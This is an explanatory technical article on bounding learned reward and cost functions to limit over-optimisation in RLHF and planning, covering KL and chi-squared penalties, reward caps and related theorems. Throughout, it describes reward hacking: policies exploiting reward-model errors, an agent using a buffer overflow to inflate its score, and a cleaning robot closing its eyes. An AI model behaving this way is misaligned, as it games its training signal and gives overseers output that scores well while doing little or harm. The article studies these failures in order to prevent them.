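# Bounded reward and cost functions as a defence against over-optimising a learned reward model

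## Learned rewards, over-optimisation and the idea of a bound

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. A reward function is bounded when the reward for any behaviour must fall between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. AI safety researchers are interested in bounds mainly because many rewards are now learned. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on human or AI judgements and use its score as a substitute for the quality they want. That score (the proxy reward) is an imperfect measure of the quality (the true reward). A system that optimises the proxy hard enough can produce outputs that score very highly but are worth little, and a bound limits how much reward such an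 output can earn.

The system being trained is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and most of the literature treats the whole response as one action with one score. A robot takes a sequence of actions and maximises its return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Returns are noisy, so many algorithms also train a critic, a network that predicts the return, to make the policy's updates less noisy. A planner instead searches over candidate action sequences and carries out those that score best.

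### Scores fitted to comparisons

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps. People judge examples of the model's output, a reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. The judgements are usually comparisons, since people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

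To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that response y beats response y′ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the average of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the recorded pairs. Developers usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that gives a single number.

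The first consequence of the formula is that scores have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every score leaves every difference unchanged, so the data fit both versions equally well. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) likewise states that pairwise data identify only reward differences. A score of 7 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

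Scores also have no ceiling. A gap of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance of winning, a gap of 5 to 99.3%, and a gap of 50 to a chance within about 2 × 10⁻²² of certainty. Direct comparisons can distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 50 only when the lower-scoring response wins, which happens about once in 150 trials with a gap of 5. Comparisons along a series of intermediate responses, each a couple of points better than the last, could in principle support a score of 50. But if the training comparisons include no responses in that range, the network has extrapolated the score, and there is no evidence that the response is ten times as good as one that scores 5, or even better at all.

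### Over-optimisation

An optimiser selects for high scores, so it tends to find the outputs whose scores are least justified. Practitioners had often noticed this, but measuring it takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation.

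They then optimised GPT-3-family language models against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-N draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the policy in many small steps. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

To compare runs they needed a measure of how far the optimised policy had moved from the reference policy, the one it started from. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from the optimised policy π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that the reference policy π_ref would seldom give. For best-of-N it has a simple formula, log N − (N − 1)/N, so that 1,000 draws come to about 6 units and 60,000 to about 10. With d for the square root of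 the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold score followed

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Both curves start at zero by definition. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Once a curve falls below zero, the policy scores worse on the gold model than it did before optimisation. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error, which is a reason for some caution, but they chose the best-of-N form using data up to N = 1,000 and it held when they later checked it at N = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at the origin, so it cannot be right for very small d. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their curves peaked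 later and higher.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extrapolation. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns that longer is better, and an optimiser can keep lengthening answers well past the point where this stops being true. Independent, normally distributed noise would not explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus such noise, and the gold score were also normally distributed, the expected gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise linearly. They therefore concluded that the noise must have some other distribution or that something else was going on.

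The set-up captures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels. Its designers acknowledged that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

Later work has mostly extended the finding. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the same reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, report that reward models that reason in text before scoring beat answer-only ones on validation tasks, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once developers optimise a policy against them. Liu and colleagues, in another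 2026 survey, stress that the error that matters is the one on the output the optimiser picks, which average accuracy on held-out comparisons does not measure.

The 2022 experiments left the relationship between over-optimisation and the amount of preference data unclear. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model the problem as choosing among normally distributed rewards using M comparisons and a KL budget K. They prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons provide no more information to guide further optimisation. They tested the dependence on M with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying M from 600 to 300,000, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model again stood in for people. The square-root-logarithmic curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold score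 when the labels were noiseless. With noisy labels it explained about 95 to 96%, and a plain logarithm did about as well. More data helps slowly, since √log M grows by only about 40% over that 500-fold increase in M.

### The KL penalty

The usual brake on over-optimisation acts on the policy's movement. Developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

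where the coefficient β sets the price of straying. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). That formula shows where the brake can slip. Take β = 1 and two responses, an ordinary one that scores 5 and a strange one that scores 50 and that the reference policy gives a billion times less often. The optimal policy prefers the strange one by a factor of roughly 35 billion, because e⁴⁵ swamps the billion. A larger β would prevent this, at the cost of holding back every honest improvement as well.

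Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in only one experiment, where it brought no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given KL distance. It made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping the run early, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. They also pointed out that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy can greatly alter its behaviour within a small KL budget.

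### Capping the reward

Another approach is to change the reward itself. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "reward capping" among ten preliminary ideas for preventing reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high proxy reward by exploiting flaws in the reward rather than by behaving as intended. Their discussion of hacking opens with an agent that finds a buffer overflow in its reward function's code and uses it to give itself an enormous score. They also foresaw that a learned reward function could have pathologically high values along at least one of its many dimensions.

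"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" briefly suggests that capping the maximum reward may be an effective solution in some cases, because a cap can prevent "extreme low-probability, high-payoff strategies". For example, a strategy that scores 50 one time in five and otherwise scores nothing averages 10, which beats a strategy that always scores 5. With rewards capped at 5, the risky strategy averages only 1, so the reliable one is better.

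*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes two limits of capping rewards. First, a cap would not stop a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess from closing its eyes. The robot would receive the ordinary reward for a clean room, and any cap low enough to withhold that reward would also withhold it from a robot that had cleaned the room. Second, designers might have to cap total reward rather than reward at each timestep. A robot that earns at most one point per mess can still make messes all day in order to clean them up, a behaviour the paper describes elsewhere as an example of hacking. The paper proposes capping tentatively, with no experiment or theorem to support it.

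### Kinds of bound

The choice of what to bound matters as much as the level of the bound. A bound can apply to a single reward, such as the score of one response or one timestep. It can also apply to the return, which limits the total from a long run of small gains, or to a penalty, which limits how much the system can lose. Capping penalties requires more care than capping gains. If a mishap carries a penalty of 5 and a disaster a penalty of 50, a cap of 5 makes the two penalties equal, and the optimiser no longer has an incentive to choose the mishap over the disaster.

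Bounds also differ in shape. A hard cap c replaces a score r with min(r, c). A saturating function such as the sigmoid approaches its limit gradually. A designer can also discard the raw score and keep only a response's rank among the other responses, or its probability of beating a reference response. The table shows the result of each method for four responses with raw scores of 0, 2, 5 and 50.

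| Reward the optimiser sees | r = 0 | r = 2 | r = 5 | r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap at 5: min(r, 5) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Sigmoid: σ(r) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Rank: share of the other three it outscores | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Probability of beating a response that scores 2: σ(r − 2) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.000 |

The hard cap leaves scores below 5 unchanged and gives no extra reward for exceeding 5. The sigmoid preserves the order of scores, but raising a score from 5 to 50 adds less than 0.01 to the reward, while raising it from 0 to 2 adds 0.38. In single-precision arithmetic, the sigmoid returns exactly 1 for any score above about 17, so it loses the order above that point. Ranks space the responses evenly, so the suspicious 50 gains as much over the 5 as the 2 gains over the 0, and the best response in a batch gets the maximum reward even if the whole batch is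 bad.

Learned scores have no natural zero, so designers need to choose a bound's position as carefully as its shape. Adding 10 to all four scores does not change the preferences they express, but the hard cap then returns 5 for every response and the sigmoid returns at least 0.9999. The shift does not change the responses' ranks, or their probabilities of beating a reference response if the reference's score shifts too. This is one reason designers often work with a centred reward, which is the response's score minus that of a reference response to the same prompt.

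The effect of a bound also depends on the optimiser. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate, so passing the scores through a sigmoid does not change its choice (rounding aside). A hard cap at 5 makes candidates that scored 5 and 50 tie, so another rule is needed to choose between them. The shape of the bounding function matters when the optimiser averages scores over chance outcomes or adds them up over time.

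All of these bounds limit the score, but they do not directly limit the error in the score. With a cap of 5, an output that deserves −3 can still score 5, which is an error of 8. Nor do the bounds directly limit how far the optimiser moves, which is the purpose of the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues argue for using the tools together because a reshaped reward cannot withstand very aggressive optimisation and weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward.

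## How a bound limits the damage from errors in the reward

Bounding the reward limits the harm from a bad reward model only if something, such as a penalty, also limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. A few lines of algebra show why, and how quickly the protection weakens as the penalty shrinks.

### True gain, proxy gain and error

Let r̂(y) be the proxy reward of a response y, r*(y) its true reward, and e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) the error, which is positive when the reward model overrates the response. Training moves the policy from π_ref to π. Taking averages under both policies and subtracting gives

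$$\text{true gain} = \text{proxy gain} - \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e]\big)$$

A reward model that overrates every response by 3 does no harm, because the 3 cancels when responses are compared. The damage comes from shifting probability towards responses that the reward model overrates more than the usual ones.

Suppose now that the proxy reward and the true reward both lie between 0 and 1, so that the error lies between −1 and 1. The total variation distance (TV) between two policies is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Each unit of moved probability can raise the average error by at most 2, the full distance from −1 to 1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that TV is at most √(KL/2). Together these give

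$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e]\big| \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

At a KL divergence of 0.02, the proxy gain and the true gain can differ by at most 0.2. At 0.5 they can differ by as much as 1, and best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of about 6, far outside the range where the inequality is informative. The inequality also cannot show that the policy has improved, because a proxy reward between 0 and 1 can gain at most TV, and the allowance for error is twice that.

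The bound on the proxy is more useful when there is also a KL penalty, because it then limits how far the policy will move. If a policy does at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised objective, its proxy gain must be at least β times its KL divergence. But a proxy reward with range R cannot gain more than R·TV, which is at most R·√(KL/2). Both can hold only if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{R^2}{2\beta^2} \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{R}{2\beta}$$

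If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss in true reward is at most TV, and therefore at most R/(2β). With R = 1 and β = 5, training can lower the true reward by at most 0.1, however bad the reward model is. With β = 0.1, the limit is 5, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1. Without a cap on the learned reward, R can be arbitrarily large, so the formula doesn't limit how far training can move the policy.

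### How much more likely an exploit can become

Averages can hide a rare disaster, so it is worth following a single response. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β), the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 is the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference policy, which lies between the smallest and largest values of that exponential. So if the proxy reward has range R,

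$$e^{-R/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \;\le\; e^{R/\beta}$$

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) state this limit in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* and use it to criticise the KL penalty, since an exponential in R/β is a very loose limit when β is small.

A reference policy might produce an exploit one time in a million that gets a proxy reward of 10,000 because of a flaw in the reward model, while ordinary responses score 0.5 and β is 0.1. Without a cap, the odds of the exploit against everything else are 10⁻⁶ × exp(99,995), so the trained policy produces practically nothing else. With a hard cap at 1, the odds are 10⁻⁶ × e⁵, or about 1.5 in 10,000. The exploit is still rare, though about 148 times as likely as under the reference policy.

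The same cap gives much less protection with a smaller β. At β = 0.05 the exploit takes about 2% of the probability, at β = 0.036 about half, and at β = 0.01 nearly all of it. The exploit takes less than half of the probability as long as the gap between ordinary scores and the cap is less than β·log(1/p), where p is the exploit's probability under the reference policy. If there are many exploits at the cap, p is their combined probability.

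Without the cap, a developer would have to raise β to about 2,000 to get the same restraint. At that setting, a response that scores 1 gains only 0.05% in relative probability over a response that scores 0. With the cap, the developer doesn't have to set β for the worst error the reward model might make.

A cap is much safer if good responses can reach it than if only exploits can. The example is pessimistic in this respect, because no honest response reaches the cap. Suppose instead that one response in a thousand is excellent and also scores 1. The exploit and the excellent responses now tie, and the KL penalty keeps tied responses in the proportions they had under the reference policy. The exploit therefore stays a thousand times rarer than the excellent responses at every β, and has only about 0.1% of the probability even at β = 0.01.

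Best-of-N has no β. A million draws include the one-in-a-million exploit 63% of the time, and best-of-N returns it if it still has the highest score after the cap. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the proxy reward and the true reward both lie between 0 and a maximum, and still proves that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical size.

Adding noise to the scores fixes this. To hide which human judgements had gone into a reward model, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, added random noise from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) to each score before picking the highest. As N grows, the choice converges on the KL-regularised optimum, with the noise scale replacing β. If the errors are normally distributed with variance s², the average overrating of the chosen response converges to s² divided by the noise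 scale, whereas under plain best-of-N it grows without limit. How soon this happens still depends on the range of the true reward. In their analysis, the required number of draws grows exponentially with the maximum reward divided by the noise scale, and is above roughly 10,000 for a maximum of 5 and a scale of 1.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The exploit above had a fixed score. A worse case arises when the reward model's error has no upper limit and larger errors become rarer only slowly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what a KL penalty can do in this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential,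 meaning that this chance multiplied by e^(tx) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but normal and exponential distributions are not.

Their first theorem says that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target mean and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference, some distribution of scores exceeds the target and stays within the limit. One such distribution raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t from p to c/t, where c is fixed. This raises the mean by about c or more, because the added probability falls on scores above t. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/p). For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

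The next table shows what is needed to raise the mean by about 5 or more in this way, for a power-law tail where the chance of exceeding t is t⁻³ and for an exponential tail where it is e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL cost, power-law tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 | 0.072 | 4.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 in 1,000,000 | 0.00014 | 5.00 |

Under the power law, the larger the scores the policy targets, the less it has to change to raise its average score by a given amount, whereas targeting rarer and larger scores doesn't reduce the change needed when the tail is exponential.

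A further theorem extends the result to language models. It requires that adding a token to the text has a deterministic outcome and that the reward depends only on the finished text, both of which hold in ordinary RLHF. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is near zero also has nearly the same average true reward. So there are policies with an arbitrarily high proxy reward and no gain in true reward, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This part of the theory does not require the error to be independent of the true reward.

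The formula for the optimal policy fails in the same situation. The average of exp(U/β) under the reference policy is infinite for every β, so no policy is optimal, and a sequence of policies can raise the penalised objective without limit. Kwa and colleagues stress that the catastrophic policies are one family among many with high scores. They think training is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence without limit, so the true reward could grow too.

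A bounded reward rules out the catastrophe as long as the bound applies to each response's score. In the first row of the table, 5 responses in 1,000 score high enough to raise the mean by 5. If no response can score above 10, the same change of policy raises the mean by at most 0.05. Applying a sigmoid to the *average* score has the opposite effect. A few enormous scores can bring the average up to 5, where the sigmoid already returns 0.993, with almost no increase in KL divergence. After that, changing anything else in the policy barely improves the objective. Kwa and colleagues show that all near-optimal policies under such an objective have a true reward close to the reference policy's.

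They also doubt that a fixed KL budget would help. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its honest responses, the frequency of its exploits and the severity of each exploit. Once the proxy reward is large, the policy can make its exploits more severe and stay within the budget by reducing either their frequency or the quality of its honest responses. Reducing quality loses much less proxy reward.

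#### The tails of real reward models

Whether this matters in practice depends on how heavy-tailed the scores of real reward models are. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and an OpenAssistant model based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

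Sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so they also used an algorithm first developed for jailbreaking to search for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The best sequence scored about 2.2, against an average of about 0.3 for Llama's own texts, but Llama would almost never generate it, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 units from Llama. In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can gain far more reward with far less divergence.

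The evidence is somewhat reassuring, but only about these two models. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and it measured the reward, which gives only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. Any reward model with a limited context length technically has a highest score, so the practical concern is scores that follow a heavy tail up to very large values.

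Light tails also do not prevent ordinary over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero if the true reward has no upper bound, both it and the error are light-tailed, and the two are independent (with a technical condition on the distribution of scores). Yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, this is probably because error and quality are dependent, so that responses with large errors tend to be bad. One of its examples shows how little dependence is needed. The true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and no errors elsewhere. Very high scores then come almost entirely from that middle band, so selecting for them can never bring the average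 true reward much above 1. This happens even though the errors average zero at every level of quality and no tail is heavy. A cap set far above ordinary scores to guard against freak values would not fix this problem.

### Charging more for rare responses

The weakness of the KL penalty is that it charges too little for making a rare response common. Moving all of the probability to the one-in-a-million exploit costs only log(1,000,000), or 13.8 units. The chi-squared divergence charges for the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

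$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

(Some papers define it as half of this.) The penalty for the same move is now a million units. Under this penalty, the best policy raises a response's probability in proportion to its score, whereas under the KL penalty the increase is exponential. The table shows the exploit's share under each penalty in the earlier example, where ordinary responses score 0.5 and the exploit scores 10,000, or 1 when capped.

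| Penalty and cap | Exploit's share at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| KL, no cap | practically 1 | practically 1 |
| KL, cap at 1 | 0.00015 | practically 1 |
| Chi-squared, no cap | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Chi-squared, cap at 1 | 0.0000035 | 0.000026 |

An exploit that scores 10,000 is still harmful under the chi-squared penalty alone, but adding a cap on the reward keeps the exploit rare even at β = 0.01. However, the chi-squared penalty also limits genuine improvement. Suppose one response in a hundred is genuinely excellent and scores 1. At β = 0.1, the share of such responses can rise to 60% under the KL penalty but only to 3.5% under the chi-squared penalty. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the chi-squared figure to 26%.

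#### Accuracy on ordinary responses

The main theoretical argument for the chi-squared divergence is that it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from one policy to another. Developers can check a reward model on responses from the reference policy, and the quantity they can hope to make small is the mean squared error there. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit for the trained policy:

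$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves a version for differences in reward between two responses, because comparisons can identify only those differences. The total variation inequality, by contrast, depends only on the range of the error, not on how good the reward model is.

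A cap also helps here by shrinking the second factor. If the exploit is worthless, its uncapped error of about 10,000 adds 10,000² × 10⁻⁶ = 100 to the mean squared error. The root-mean-square error is then at least 10, even if the reward model is perfect on the other 999,999 responses in a million. A cap of 1 reduces the exploit's contribution to the root-mean-square error to 0.001.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses to show that a KL penalty can fail even when every reward lies between 0 and 1. The reference policy gives a safe response half of the time, and its true reward is 0.5. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. Their true rewards are 1 and 0, and there is a fair chance that neither appears in the data, so the reward model may swap their rewards. The fourth response has a true reward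 of 0 and the remaining probability.

With n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, a KL-regularised policy optimised against the mistaken reward model gives the worthless rare response 69% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.16, below the reference policy's 0.25. With a chi-squared penalty and the same β, the policy gives that response only 0.035% of the time and the safe response nearly always, for a true reward of 0.50. The paper proves that in this construction the KL-regularised policy suffers a substantial loss for every β up to 1/(2 log n), and that a larger β generally keeps it too close to the reference policy.

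χ²-preference optimisation limits over-optimisation with a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model and aims at the same optimum as KL-regularised RLHF. DPO uses the logarithm of π/π_ref, the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. χ²-preference optimisation adds the ratio itself to that logarithm. If R is the range of the rewards and β is the strength of the regularisation, no response can then become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference policy, up to a constant factor, whereas the KL penalty allows exp(R/β). The method's guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy for its regularised objective, and the error term includes a factor of e^(2R), which is about 7 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R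 is 5. This factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which comparisons carry very little information about large differences in reward. A wide range of true rewards therefore makes the reward both harder to learn and easier to exploit.

Huang, Block and colleagues applied the same penalty to best-of-N. Their algorithm draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that rises linearly with its score above a threshold. The known maximum score is used to keep these probabilities below 1. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N with an OpenAssistant reward model rose and then fell as N increased, while the proxy score kept rising. With the new algorithm, the proxy score stopped rising at a level set by β, and accuracy did not fall. They also proved that for any algorithm there are cases where the loss relative to a target policy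 is at least a quarter of √((1 + χ²)·E[e²]), with χ² now measured for the target policy. No algorithm using the same scores can therefore guarantee an improvement on the Cauchy–Schwarz limit of more than a constant factor.

#### Correlated proxies

A second line of work arrives at the chi-squared divergence without assuming any bound on the reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over what the reference policy does, and they speak of reward hacking when optimising it leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. Measuring each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy, they prove that

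$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Unlike the total variation inequality, this one can be used to show that the true reward has improved. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees an increase in the true reward. But developers have to know ρ, and a few absurd scores can greatly reduce it. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the proxy is exact except on the one-in-a-million exploit. The uncapped exploit lowers ρ to about 0.02, and a cap at 1 restores it to nearly 1.

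Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings, with five training runs for each choice of penalty and coefficient. In the language-model setting, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. With the best coefficients, the KL penalty reached a median of 16.81 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and the chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The difference between the medians is small relative to that spread, so the better argument for chi-squared here is that its results varied less between runs.

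In tasks with many steps, the choice of what to compare mattered more than the choice of divergence. A simulated insulin controller can stay close to the reference policy in each dose and still take the patient's glucose far out of the healthy range. Penalising differences in doses left the controller no better than the reference policy, regardless of the divergence. Penalising differences in how often it visited each combination of state and action closed most of the gap to a controller trained on the true reward, and here KL did almost as well as chi-squared. For a language model that gives one response to one prompt, the two comparisons are the same. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and recasts the problem as robust optimisation.

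### What a bound leaves unchanged

All of the protection described so far came from a trade-off between the score and something else. Without a trade-off, applying a strictly increasing function f to the score makes no difference, because the same response still scores highest, as with best-of-N and the sigmoid. A system that can search all responses to one prompt and has nothing else to weigh will therefore pick the same exploit whether its reward is 10,000 or 0.9999. The same is true of a robot if f applies to the total score of a whole trajectory whose outcome is certain.

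A saturating function can therefore help in four ways. Besides weakening the score relative to a penalty, it changes the balance between prompts that share one set of network weights. An update that gains 50 points on one prompt and loses 2 points on each of ten others raises the total raw score, but it lowers the total if the cap limits the gain to 5. A saturating function also changes choices between risky and reliable strategies, as in the earlier example. Finally, it can slow training. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 at a score of 0 and about 0.007 at a score of 5, so a policy that already scores 5 gets little push to go higher. This slowdown protects against errors in the reward only if training is short.

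A bounded proxy also puts no bound on true harm. The guarantee of a loss of at most R/(2β) assumed that the *true* reward lies between 0 and 1, and a developer cannot bring that about by capping the proxy. Suppose that the exploit in the running example does a million units of real damage. The reference policy causes an expected loss of 1 unit per response. With the cap at 1 and β = 0.1, the trained policy causes an expected loss of about 148, although no proxy reward ever exceeds 1. (Errors in a model of the world, as opposed to the reward, can cause further losses that none of these inequalities cover.)

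Capping the reward can even introduce an error where there was none. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

#### Proxies that are safe to optimise

Even if a proxy reward is bounded, simple and conservative, increasing it can generally still make things worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward function hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They prove that over all policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or at least one of them rates every policy the same.

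The proof is easiest to follow when a policy may toss a coin at the start and then commit to one of two plans. Suppose the true reward and the proxy are an unhackable pair, neither of them constant, and that one policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Under the true reward, any third policy is as good as some mixture of the best and the worst. Under the proxy, it is also as good as some mixture of the two. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the third policy under one reward and worse under the other, which makes the pair hackable. The mixtures must therefore agree for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

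A capped reward is still a reward function, so the theorem applies to it, even when the reward being capped is perfect. If a one-in-five chance of 50 is truly worth more than a certain 5, capping the reward at 5 reverses that order. Skalse and colleagues use a bounded proxy in one of their illustrations, a step function that roughly resembles a bell-shaped true reward, and the pair is hackable for the same reason.

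The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, because every true reward then has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks them differently, treating some unequal policies as equal. That proxy might not be a capped version of the reward a developer has.

Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". It counts a disagreement between two policies even if no training run would ever reach them, and it counts a small disagreement as much as a catastrophic one. A hackable reward is also far from certain to be hacked. They conclude that to prevent reward hacking in practice, developers must restrict the set of possible policies, control the optimisation, or stop optimising a reward altogether.

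## Bounded costs, inaccurate models and capped penalties

A planner can choose badly even when its reward is correct, because it may mispredict where its actions will lead. Control engineers usually describe the task as minimising a cost rather than maximising a reward. Capping the cost limits how much one wrong prediction can distort the comparison between plans. The cap also weakens the planner's incentive to avoid real disasters, which is the main objection to it.

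### How far a wrong model misjudges a plan

Suppose that each step costs between 0 and C, and that the discount factor is γ. Let V(s) be the true expected total discounted cost of following some policy from state s, so V(s) lies between 0 and C/(1 − γ). The planner doesn't have access to the true next-state probabilities P, so it uses a model P̂. Let V̂(s) be the expected total discounted cost of the same policy under P̂. Assume that the total variation distance between P̂ and P is at most ε for every state and action.

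Both totals include the same cost for the current step, so they differ only in what comes afterwards:

$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat V(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\hat V(s') - V(s')\big]$$

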